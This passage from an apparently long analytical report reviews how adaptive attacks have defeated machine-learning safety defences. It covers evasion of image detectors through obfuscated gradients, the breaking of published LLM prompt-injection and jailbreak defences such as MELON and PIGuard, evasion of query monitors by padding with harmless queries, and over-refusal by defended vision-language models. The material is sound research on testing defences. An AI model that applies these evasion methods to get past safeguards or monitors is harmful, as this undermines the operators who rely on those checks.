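| AES | Key of 128 to 256 bits | Restores security after a key leaks | Still in use |
| MIFARE Classic | 48-bit key | Small, since attackers can find the new key in under a second | Operators moved to cards with established ciphers |
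| A5/1 | 64-bit key | Small, since attackers can find the new key in minutes | The industry introduced a cipher with a public specification |
| WEP | 40- or 104-bit key | Small, since network traffic leaks the new key | The industry replaced the method |
| Spam filters | Learned word weights | Helps until spammers adapt | Authors kept retraining them |
| SDMI watermarks | Pattern of the mark | None for songs already sold | SDMI adopted none |
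| NeuralHash | List of hashes and the second hash | Does not prevent evasion | Apple abandoned the system |

AES has lasted partly because a longer key adds far more work for the attacker than for the user. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. At the same speed, the machine that could try every MIFARE Classic key in 50 minutes would need about 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key. However, the smallest AES circuit that Nohl and colleagues knew of took up about eight times as much chip area as CRYPTO1.

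A spam filter has no comparable setting. Its author can lower the threshold to block more spam, but the filter will then block more legitimate mail too. Graham, in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, thought blocking legitimate mail was so much worse than letting spam through that it should count as a different kind of error. Developers of a safety defence face the same trade-off with false refusals.

Ciphers and spam filters also differ in how they grant access. A cipher works for anyone who holds the key, whatever they want to say, and its designers can choose any transformation that is hard to reverse without the key. A spam filter has to accept messages from strangers who hold no key and classify them by content. Its owner cares whether people want the message, but the filter measures something simpler, such as word frequencies. A spammer looks for unwanted messages that the filter will pass,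 and there are endless ways to word an advertisement. Guard models and refusal training face the same problem, since anyone can send a request and the defence has to assess whether answering it would cause harm.

Ciphers did not always last, since three of the four in the table failed. Spam filters remained useful despite needing revision, because an unwanted advertisement does little damage and a filter can let a few through while its author retrains it. For a safety defence, the tolerable failure rate depends on the harm. The same rate might be acceptable for insults but unacceptable for instructions that could help someone kill many people.

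### What the record leaves out

These cases are well known partly because the defences failed. The owner of a secret filter that withstood ten years of attacks would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Suppose 1,000 companies hid the designs of their defences, attackers broke 50 of the defences, and all 50 failures became famous. A list of the famous cases would suggest that such defences always fail, although only 5% did.

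Secret checks may have protected London's Oyster cards after researchers broke MIFARE Classic. American Banker's *Oyster System Still Secure, Agency Contends* reports that the transport authority's Oyster development manager said it could spot cloned cards immediately, but would not explain how. The authority's director of fares knew of no cloned Oyster cards, despite reports that researchers had cloned or altered one and travelled on it. The authority's count includes only the clones that its checks caught, so it can't show whether they missed any.

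Some failures stay hidden too. A lawyer for SDMI warned Craver's team in April 2001 that publishing its findings could lead to legal action, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. The team first presented the paper publicly that August, IT World Canada reported. NXP asked a court to block publication of the MIFARE Classic research and lost in July 2008, according to Radboud University. Other researchers may have given in to similar pressure, and criminals or intelligence agencies that break a system usually benefit from keeping quiet. Nobody knows whether the public record omits more failures than successes.

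The same gaps affect the dates. The designs took from a few weeks to 14 years to become public, but this range leaves out designs that are still secret, so it probably understates how long secrecy lasts. The range could also overstate this, because someone may have learned a design before researchers published it.

No one ran the same system with and without disclosure. If NXP's predecessor had published CRYPTO1 in the 1990s, attackers might have broken it within a year, or reviewers might have persuaded the company to fix it before selling a billion units. Of the secret designs, MIFARE Classic failed and SKIPJACK largely held; of the public ones, WEP failed and AES held. All four outcomes are possible, but we cannot estimate how common each one is from a handful of famous examples.

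The evidence for premise 1, that serious attackers learn or infer the design, is strongest where the defender gives attackers the system itself, as the makers of cards, phones and computers did. It is weaker for defences that run on a company's own servers, where the SDMI and spam cases show only that attackers can learn enough from responses to succeed. For premise 2, the cases show that a good record before anyone attacks seriously, whether 14 quiet years or three errors in 100 million, is poor evidence of how well a defence will work once they do. They do not show that untested defences "usually" fail.

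The spam experiments come closest to a controlled comparison. Lowd and Meek attacked the same filters with and without feedback, and feedback reduced the number of words needed from somewhat under 150 to 30. Because the attackers in both conditions knew how such filters work, the difference measures the value of being able to probe a particular filter. It does not show how much the attackers gained from knowing the method.

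## Adaptive attackers and what they did to machine-learning defences

A spammer who sends test messages to a filter and rewrites the ones it blocks is making an adaptive attack. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly used adaptive attacks against machine-learning defences, often against ten or more defences at a time. Their results are a better guide than the history of ciphers and spam filters to how often defences fail against an attacker who knows their design.

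### The attacker moves after the defender

In an adaptive test, the defender first commits to a complete defence, including its code, settings and training, and the attacker then looks for the input that works best against it. A static test uses attacks that were chosen before the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has fully specified the defence, using knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can construct a new attack.

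Let s(x, D) be the probability that input x produces harmful output despite D. A static test with n collected attacks a₁, a₂ and so on measures an average:

static score = (1/n) ∑ᵢ s(aᵢ, D)

An adaptive test aims at a maximum:

adaptive score = max s(x, D), over every x the attacker can find within budget B

The attacker's budget may be queries, computing time, money or people. An attacker who can also use the collected attacks will do at least as well as the average of those attacks, and often much better. If a single input always works, the adaptive score is 100%, no matter how many other inputs fail.

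Nobody can calculate this maximum for a realistic model, because there are too many possible inputs. So testers run the strongest search they can and report the best result, which is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

Testers can also score each request separately, counting the defence as broken on that request if any attack succeeds. Suppose attack A works on 30 of 100 harmful requests and attack B works on a different 30. Each attack has a success rate of 30%, but someone who can use both gets answers to 60 requests. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the best attack for each input, since a real attacker isn't limited to one method.

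### Repeated attempts and feedback

Attackers gain from repetition even if they learn nothing along the way. Suppose each fresh variant of an attack passes a filter with probability 0.02, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 variants passes is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. Thirty-five variants already give slightly better than even odds.

Independence is a strong assumption, because variants of one trick tend to fail together and some requests are harder to get through than others. If half of all requests never succeed and the other half succeed 4% of the time, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time on average, but 100 attempts succeed for only 49% of requests. Measured success rates follow this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong prompt injection got past the safeguards of Anthropic's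 Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%.

An attacker who gets feedback can use each failed attempt to improve the next. A combination lock with four digits has 10,000 settings, and a thief who learns only whether it opens needs about 5,000 tries on average. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, 40 tries are always enough. Some defences provide similar clues, since a filter may return a confidence score, and a model may answer part of a request or change its reason for refusing.

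In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much feedback helps language models attack other models. In three scenarios, each attacker had up to 15 attempts to make another model break a rule, such as keeping a password secret. Attackers that could read their earlier attempts and the responses succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Those without this history succeeded in none, despite having the same number of attempts. The sample is small, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

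The full experiment had 21 scenarios and three strong models, each playing both attacker and defender. On the first attempt, attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defending model. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 7.9% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rates were still rising when the attempts ran out.

Jain and colleagues then replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The same sequence worked again on the original model in 67% of trials, but on the other two models in only 12%. Testing a new system with attacks that beat other systems can therefore make it look much safer than it is. Transfer also varied with direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

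### Detectors for altered images

The first large retest of this kind was of image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. By 2017 researchers had known for several years that tiny perturbations could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Many had failed to make classifiers immune, so they tried to detect the altered pictures and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from the first seven papers to propose them.

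They gave the attacker three levels of knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge did not know that a detector existed. One with limited knowledge knew what kind of detector it was and how its developers had trained it, but did not have the trained detector. An attacker with perfect knowledge knew all of this and also had the trained detector.

Grosse and colleagues' detector was a classifier with an extra category for altered images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the altered images made by an attacker with zero knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge searched for images that would fool the whole system and succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed without the defence. To simulate limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner trained one copy of the system on half the data, built attacks against it, and tried them on a second copy trained on the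 other half. These attacks worked 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended classifier, so hiding the trained weights gave the defender almost no protection once the attacker knew the method.

Some detectors relied on a quirk of the test data. The border pixels in the digit images are almost always black, but they tended to be slightly lighter in altered images. A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel worked on the digits because of this difference. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between altered and ordinary images when they used small colour photographs, which have no such border.

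The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flagged images on which the runs disagreed. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and they would have greatly overestimated it had they stopped there. They worked out that their measure of progress suited the defence badly, replaced it, and then succeeded 98% of the time. On colour photographs, the attack needed changes five times larger than without the defence, though they were still invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence of the ten that they had not completely broken.

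Attackers with perfect knowledge of the detectors defeated all ten. Six detectors were also much less effective than their developers had believed against attackers who did not know a detector was there. Those developers had mostly tested against weak attacks, so part of the failure was not due to attackers knowing the design.

### How a defence can hide the search signal

White-box attacks on an image classifier usually use the gradient, a list showing how a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's output. The attacker changes the image slightly in the most promising direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats. A defence can disrupt this search without eliminating the images that fool the classifier.

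Suppose a filter gives each input a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything scoring 0.5 or more. If a small change to an input lowers its score from 0.83 to 0.81, the attacker knows to continue in that direction. If the developer then rounds scores to whole numbers, both versions score 1 and the attacker can't see any progress. But every input that passed before still passes, because rounding doesn't change which inputs score below 0.5. A search that depends on the score will fail, and the developer may mistake this failure for robustness.

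Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe three ways to produce it. Rounding and similar operations remove the slope that the attacker follows. Randomness makes the slope point in a different direction each time. A very long chain of calculations can shrink the slope almost to nothing or make it uselessly large. Attackers can counter the first by replacing the operation with a smooth approximation when they calculate the slope, the second by averaging over many random draws, and the third by restating the problem so that the slope stays usable.

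To find out how common the effect was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attackers without relying on a mathematical proof. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models the developers had chosen.

One of the seven defences resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border. Its developers reported that the classifier still labelled 32.8% of pictures correctly under their strongest attack. They dismissed an attack covering more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over the choices, and accuracy fell to 0%.

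Another defence converted pixel values into rows of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks that they keep generating against it, the defence appeared to keep 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieved alone. In the developers' own tests, images altered using a different model had already lowered accuracy to 67%, although a white-box attacker should do at least as well as someone working from another model. Athalye and colleagues list this among several signs that a search is failing for technical reasons. Another is that random guessing finds successful inputs where a gradient-guided search does not.

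The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their developers' modest claims. The stronger defence kept 47% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by about 3% of its range, compared with 95% for an ordinary classifier on unaltered pictures. It was robust only to the kind of perturbation used in its training.

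### When developers ran adaptive tests themselves

Researchers took these results seriously. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences that their developers had tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The newer defences still held up poorly, so a lack of adaptive testing was probably not the main problem.

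Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them, reducing accuracy well below the published figures. Most of the defences gave no extra robustness. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply. The attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how their own defence differed. Others had designed attacks to optimise a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could have ended with an image the classifier labelled correctly. Some defences had several components, but only one or two mattered, so an attacker who identified those could ignore the rest.

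One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, replaced a standard part of the network with one that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to a picture then make the output change abruptly, so the attacker can't get a useful gradient. The designers did this deliberately, two years after Athalye and colleagues published their warning.

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that attackers have to tailor adaptive attacks to each one. A claim like "we tested against adaptive attacks" is therefore weak evidence by itself. Its value depends on how well the testers understood the defence and how hard they tried to break it. A developer may know the design best, but has less reason than an outsider to keep trying to break it after the first few attacks fail.

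### Twelve defences for text models

Language models brought new defences and, at first, a return to weaker testing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, complained that most developers were using fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack software with small budgets. They judged this worse than the practice in image classification a decade earlier. Their team, with members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences fell into four groups:

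- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. RPO adds an instruction that its developers optimised to resist jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that flag suspicious text.
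- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

The attackers also came in four types, all of which proposed inputs, scored the results and used the best ones to make better proposals. The first type used gradients, which are unreliable for text because words do not vary smoothly as pixels do, and the team used it only on RPO. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for inputs that came closer to success. The third used evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote promising inputs over many rounds. The fourth consisted of more than 500 people who took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

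The evolutionary search needed feedback on how close each attempt came to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues note that a bare report of success or failure would reduce the search to random guessing, so they gave it the target's responses and a rating from 1 to 10 by another model. Against filters, they also gave it the filter's confidence score, which many real attackers would not have.

Reinforcement learning achieved a 98% attack success rate against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it succeeded against StruQ in every case. The gradient attack reached 96% against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker tried to make a model do a different task from the one assigned, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a static test, but the search attack reached 96%.

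Most of the remaining results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email while reading text that an attacker may have planted. The search could use at most 800 queries per scenario. The table shows how seven of the defences performed with two underlying models.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
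|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the Spotlighting result as a rise in attack success from about 1% to over 95%. The 1% comes from a test of Spotlighting on a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training, and the search raised attack success on that model to 99%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack.

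PIGuard did best with Gemini, at 71%, but the system using it completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Its developers could perhaps make it less strict, but nobody knows how much of its resistance would remain if they did.

The choice of model mattered as much as most of the defences. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a static test would have given every system using that model a perfect score. The search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. These are serious failures, but Spotlighting and PIGuard lowered the rate from the 75% it reached without them. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

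As a group, people did better than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them may have tried a scenario that the search attempted in a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored below the search. One skilled person was therefore about as good as one automated run, and the group's advantage came largely from its size and variety.

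The competition also shows that a low average success rate is weak evidence of security. Only 0.3% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash protected by MELON, but participants eventually beat every challenge, and an attacker who finds one working input can reuse it.

### What knowledge of MELON added

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON both with and without knowledge of how it works, which helps separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of persistence. MELON protects a tool-using model by running the model twice. The first run carries out the user's request. The second run replaces it with a harmless request to summarise the material the tools return. If the model takes the same action in both runs, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material rather than the user, and MELON raises an alarm. Its developers relied on the attacker not knowing about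 the replacement request.

Against Llama 3.3 70B defended by MELON, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence. By trial and error, it found text that triggered the action only in the real run. When Nasr and colleagues gave it the MELON paper and a description of the implementation, its success rate rose to 95%.

Most of the increase over the fixed attack, 53 of 72 percentage points, therefore came from searching with feedback. Knowledge of the defence added the other 19 points and cut the attacker's failures from 24% to 5%. For an operator who depended on secrecy, the 76% success rate would be more worrying, because an attacker could reach it without ever having heard of MELON. This is one defence on one model, though, and secrecy may help more or less elsewhere.

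The result qualifies the argument for informed testing, since the attacker did nearly as well without knowing the design. But the attacker had to use feedback to adapt its attacks, and a larger collection of ready-made attacks would not have replaced that search. A description of the defence mainly helps a tester find the same weaknesses sooner, along with some that a search without it would miss.

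### How representative the broken defences are

The four retests covered 44 defences, and the attackers wholly or partly defeated 42. This is better evidence than a list of famous failures, because the researchers mostly did not choose defences for being easy to break. Carlini and Wagner chose the first papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues chose every paper at one conference that met their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues looked for variety, but they reported on every defence they initially selected.

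Athalye and colleagues excluded two defences that came with mathematical proofs. Nasr and colleagues skipped systems such as CaMeL, which plan a model's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would necessarily have failed in most of the scenarios. The evidence that defences "usually" fail therefore applies only to those that rely on a model's learned judgement, which include refusal training and guard models for VLMs.

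Later work on text models also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for a small model, Qwen3-4B, and found that average attack success rose from 21.7% with the strongest static attacks to 41.8% with the strongest adaptive ones. That increase is large, but much smaller than the jumps from near zero to over 90% in Nasr and colleagues' best-known results. For Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 11.5 percentage points.

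*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks automatically, restored substantial success rates against most defences that had stopped its static attack. DRIFT, which enforces rules on what a model may do and isolates suspicious text, was an exception. Success rates against it stayed low, though adaptation raised them from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o mini and from 0.3% to 1.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

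In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine defensive setups, adapting over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking for secrets is easier than filtering harmful answers, because the operator knows in advance which secrets to protect, while nobody can list every harmful answer to every request.

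CaMeL and DRIFT also depend on separating the user's instructions from text that someone else planted, so that they can limit what the planted text can do. A jailbreak lacks this distinction because the user is the attacker, and the harmful instruction comes from the person the system is supposed to obey.

Model developers have also made progress since Nasr and colleagues' tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and the result applies only to attacks like those tested. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, is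 similarly cautious about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to trick an AI assistant failed. He thinks the training of recent models has made such attacks much harder, but he would still not rely on that training where an attack could do irreversible damage.

### Whether such a strong attacker is realistic

Several security researchers think the retests set the wrong standard. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers give attackers unrealistic powers, such as full access to a model and unlimited queries, and then expect defences to be almost perfect. A real model is part of a larger system with accounts, logs and people who can respond to an attack. In one of the real incidents they cite, attackers got past a phishing detector by blurring or cropping images or misspelling words, without using any published attack algorithm.

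Eykholt and colleagues also think the standard discourages work on defences. Reviewers may reject a proposed defence because they suspect some adaptive attack would break it, even when they can't name one. Eykholt's team counted 21 papers on attacks of this kind at two major security conferences in 2023, and only 4 on defences.

To show how defences outside the model can help, they added a monitor for near-identical queries, which an attacker typically sends while refining an image. The attacks eventually succeeded in all 100 trials against an adversarially trained image classifier without the monitor. When the monitor was added, a white-box attack succeeded before it was detected in 7 trials, and a black-box attack in 13. The monitor raised no false alarms on about 132,000 ordinary images and voice commands.

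Eykholt and colleagues then adapted their own attack. They sent 35 harmless queries between suspicious ones, which raised their successes to 25 and 23. With more harmless queries, they could push the earlier suspicious ones out of the monitor's memory and succeed almost every time. The extra queries make an attack slower and more expensive, and an attacker who misjudges the monitor's memory gets caught. But an attacker can also build a copy of the model and rehearse on that, which the monitor can't detect. Text is also harder to monitor this way, because two wordings of the same request may have little in common.

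Athalye and colleagues had argued that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power is meaningless. A defence that takes ten seconds to break, they wrote, is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues take a similar view. They wanted to know whether each defence was effective, not how much computation it would take to break. They accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as it does for ciphers, but a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of rented processors is not secure in that sense.

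The attacks in their experiments also needed only a modest number of queries. In the scenarios where the search succeeded against defended versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 14 and 46, depending on the defence, which an ordinary customer could send in an afternoon. The objection to unlimited attackers is therefore weak against these results, though it is stronger against the assumption that the attacker sees a filter's confidence scores, since an operator can easily withhold them.

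The two sides disagree less about partial defences than their language suggests. Nasr and colleagues say that filters can block unsophisticated attacks, and call filters a "useful—but limited—component" of a broader defence. They object to treating a filter as a solution, and report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. VentureBeat reports an example of partial protection for Claude Opus 4.6. On tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen, 200 attempts at prompt injection succeeded 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

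The value of a weak filter depends partly on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a filter reduces the success rate per attempt from 20% to 2%. If attempts are free and independent, a patient attacker gets through either way. Now suppose that each attempt also has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. The probability of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + q)

where p is the chance of success per attempt and q the chance of closure. Without the filter it is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. With the filter it is 0.02 / 0.07, or about 29%. The filter has become much more useful because the attacker can't keep trying. An attacker who opens five accounts in turn, however, gets back to about 81%.

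A test can therefore reasonably limit the attacker's budget if the operator enforces the same limit. A test capped at 100 queries provides little evidence about a service where a blocked user can return under another name, and no evidence about a model whose weights anyone can download.

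## How defences for vision-language models have been tested

By 2024, research on vision-language models (VLMs) had found that simple jailbreaks worked most of the time and that simple defences stopped nearly all of them. If these results were sound, a developer could protect a VLM with some extra fine-tuning or a paragraph of instructions. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) asked how both findings could be true, and concluded that much of the defences' apparent success came from how researchers were testing them.

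### Attack success from 90% to zero

Guo's team ran four collections of attacks against six open-weight models released between December 2023 and August 2024. One, FigStep, has 500 requests presented as images of typed text. Another, MM-SafetyBench, has 5,040 pairs of questions and images in 13 categories, from illegal activity to financial advice. Without added defences, the FigStep attacks succeeded 32% to 66% of the time and the MM-SafetyBench attacks 60% to 87%, depending on the model.

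The team then looked at published results for two defences. VLGuard is a form of refusal training in which developers fine-tune a VLM on a dataset of harmful and harmless examples, also called VLGuard. AdaShield leaves the model unchanged and adds a protective prompt, which software refines automatically. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, according to each defence's developers.

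| Defence | Model | Test | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| VLGuard | LLaVA-1.5-13B | FigStep | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| VLGuard | MiniGPT-v2 | FigStep | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| VLGuard | MiniGPT-v2 | VLGuard, harmful images | 87.3% | 10.2% |
| AdaShield | LLaVA-1.5-13B | FigStep | 70.5% | 10.5% |
| AdaShield | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MM-SafetyBench | 75.8% | 15.2% |
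| AdaShield | CogVLM | MM-SafetyBench | 83.6% | 1.4% |
| AdaShield | MiniGPT-v2-13B | MM-SafetyBench | 65.8% | 0.0% |

A few scores stay between 10% and 15%, but the reductions are very large. Guo and colleagues found that the defences also worked on collections of attacks that were new to them, so the defences had not simply memorised one benchmark.

Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5-13B complied with 93% of FigStep requests in VLGuard's test, 70% in AdaShield's and 53% in Guo's. All three used the same model and benchmark, so the teams must have run or scored the test differently. Because the results differ by up to 40 percentage points even without a defence, we can't compare VLGuard's scores with AdaShield's.

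### False refusals behind the low scores

Guo and colleagues' first explanation for the low scores was that the defended models refused too much. They asked the models to describe harmless images, and separately gave them questions from MM-SafetyBench that its makers had rewritten to remove harmful content. Models with VLGuard or AdaShield often refused both. Some of the rewritten questions made little sense without their original images, so the team looked mainly at how much adding a defence increased refusals.

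Hao, Wang and colleagues later measured the problem for AdaShield in *Tit-for-Tat* (2025). Without a defence, three VLMs gave acceptable answers to between 94% and 97% of harmless requests based on MM-SafetyBench. With AdaShield, the share fell to 66% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 54% for a version of MiniGPT and 37% for Qwen-VL-Chat. Hao's team was promoting a rival defence, but their result agrees with Guo's.

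The choice of harmless requests greatly affected the results. On those in the VLGuard collection, the same three models with AdaShield gave acceptable answers 97%, 79% and 96% of the time. A developer who had tested only LLaVA and Qwen on that collection would have seen almost no problem. General ability tests can also fail to reveal the problem. When Hao's team added AdaShield to LLaVA, its score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images, fell only from 36.8 to 36.3, yet it failed to answer a third of the harmless MM-SafetyBench requests acceptably. Few ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones, so a model can answer them well and still refuse harmless questions about subjects such as bleach.

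### Judges that count apologies

The second explanation concerns the judge. Many of these studies used a keyword rule that looks for refusals such as "I'm sorry", and others used a model such as Llama Guard. Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each calls an answer harmful. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most of the values were close to zero or negative.

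A low kappa can be misleading when harmful answers are rare. If two judges each call 5 answers in 100 harmful but pick entirely different ones, they agree on 90 answers, slightly fewer than the 90.5 expected by chance, so kappa is about −0.05. Yet their attack success rates would both be 5%. Guo's result means that at least one judge was often wrong about which answers were harmful, so a rate based on such judgements could be too high or too low. It doesn't prove that the published rates are far off.

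To show how badly a keyword rule can fail, Guo and colleagues built a fake defence: they told three models to answer every question and then add "I'm sorry". Measured attack success on FigStep fell almost to zero. On the harmless questions in MM-Vet, the measured refusal rate rose from zero to nearly 100%, while the accuracy of one model, InternVL2, dropped only slightly. InternVL2 was still answering the questions, but the rule counted its answers as refusals.

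The keyword rule also counted some refusals as successful attacks. Guo's team used text-only language models to screen questions, and tried giving them a written description of each image. With the descriptions, the measured attack success rate for one screening model, Qwen2.5, rose from 11% to 80% on one part of the VLGuard collection. The researchers read its responses and found that it had often refused in words that weren't on the keyword list.

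A judge that reads the whole answer should not count it as a refusal just because it contains an added apology, and several later studies use such a judge. Judging answers better and counting false refusals fairly would fix the problems that Guo and colleagues identified, but the tests would still be static.

### An audit of five defences

We can check a paper that proposes a defence for two things that a static test leaves out: whether the attacker knew about the defence and whether anyone redesigned an attack to beat it. The five defences below act at several of the points where a VLM's operator can intervene. They are examples, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of all VLM defences developers have tested properly.

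*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) is meant to detect perturbed images. Guo's team proposes its text-only screening model as a kind of guard model. Hao's team adds a fixed "defensive image" to every picture the user sends. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a VLM's internal values while it generates text. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents LoD, a detector that reads these internal values.

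| Defence | Mechanism | Attacks in the tests | Did the attacker know the defence? | Did the team redesign an attack for it? | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck, by Fares and colleagues | Generates a new image from the VLM's caption and compares it with the original | Perturbations | Yes, fully or partly, in one test | Yes | Counted only within overall accuracy |
| Text-only screening, by Guo and colleagues | A language model checks the question before the VLM answers | Four fixed collections | No | No | No rate; a judge compared the quality of harmless answers |
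| LoD, by Liang and colleagues | Flags unusual patterns in the VLM's internal values | Six published attacks | No | No | About 10% expected at the chosen threshold |
| Defensive image, by Hao and colleagues | Adds a fixed image and written safety instructions to each request | Two fixed collections, harmful text and perturbations | No | No | 3% to 9% of harmless MM-SafetyBench requests failed, against 3% to 6% without it |
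| SafeSteer, by Zeng and colleagues | Shifts internal values towards safe answers when a classifier detects risk | Plain requests and seven published attacks | No, in the main tests | Yes, with results only in an appendix | No rate; MM-Vet score only |

MirrorCheck comes closest to Kerckhoffs's standard. It assumes that a perturbation makes the VLM describe something that isn't in the picture, so an image generated from that description will look different from the original. An image encoder measures how similar the two images are. In ordinary tests, the most reliable encoder was 63% to 98% accurate, depending on the model and the attack. Detectors adapted from image classification mostly did worse.

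Fares and colleagues then redesigned an attack to fool the VLM and the similarity check together. With one encoder, MirrorCheck classified 90% of images correctly when the attacker did not know which encoder it used, but only 55% when the attacker did. That is slightly better than chance if half the images were altered. Using five encoders raised accuracy to 75% against an attacker who knew them all. Adding random noise to the five encoders raised it to 85%, but noise did not help with a single encoder.

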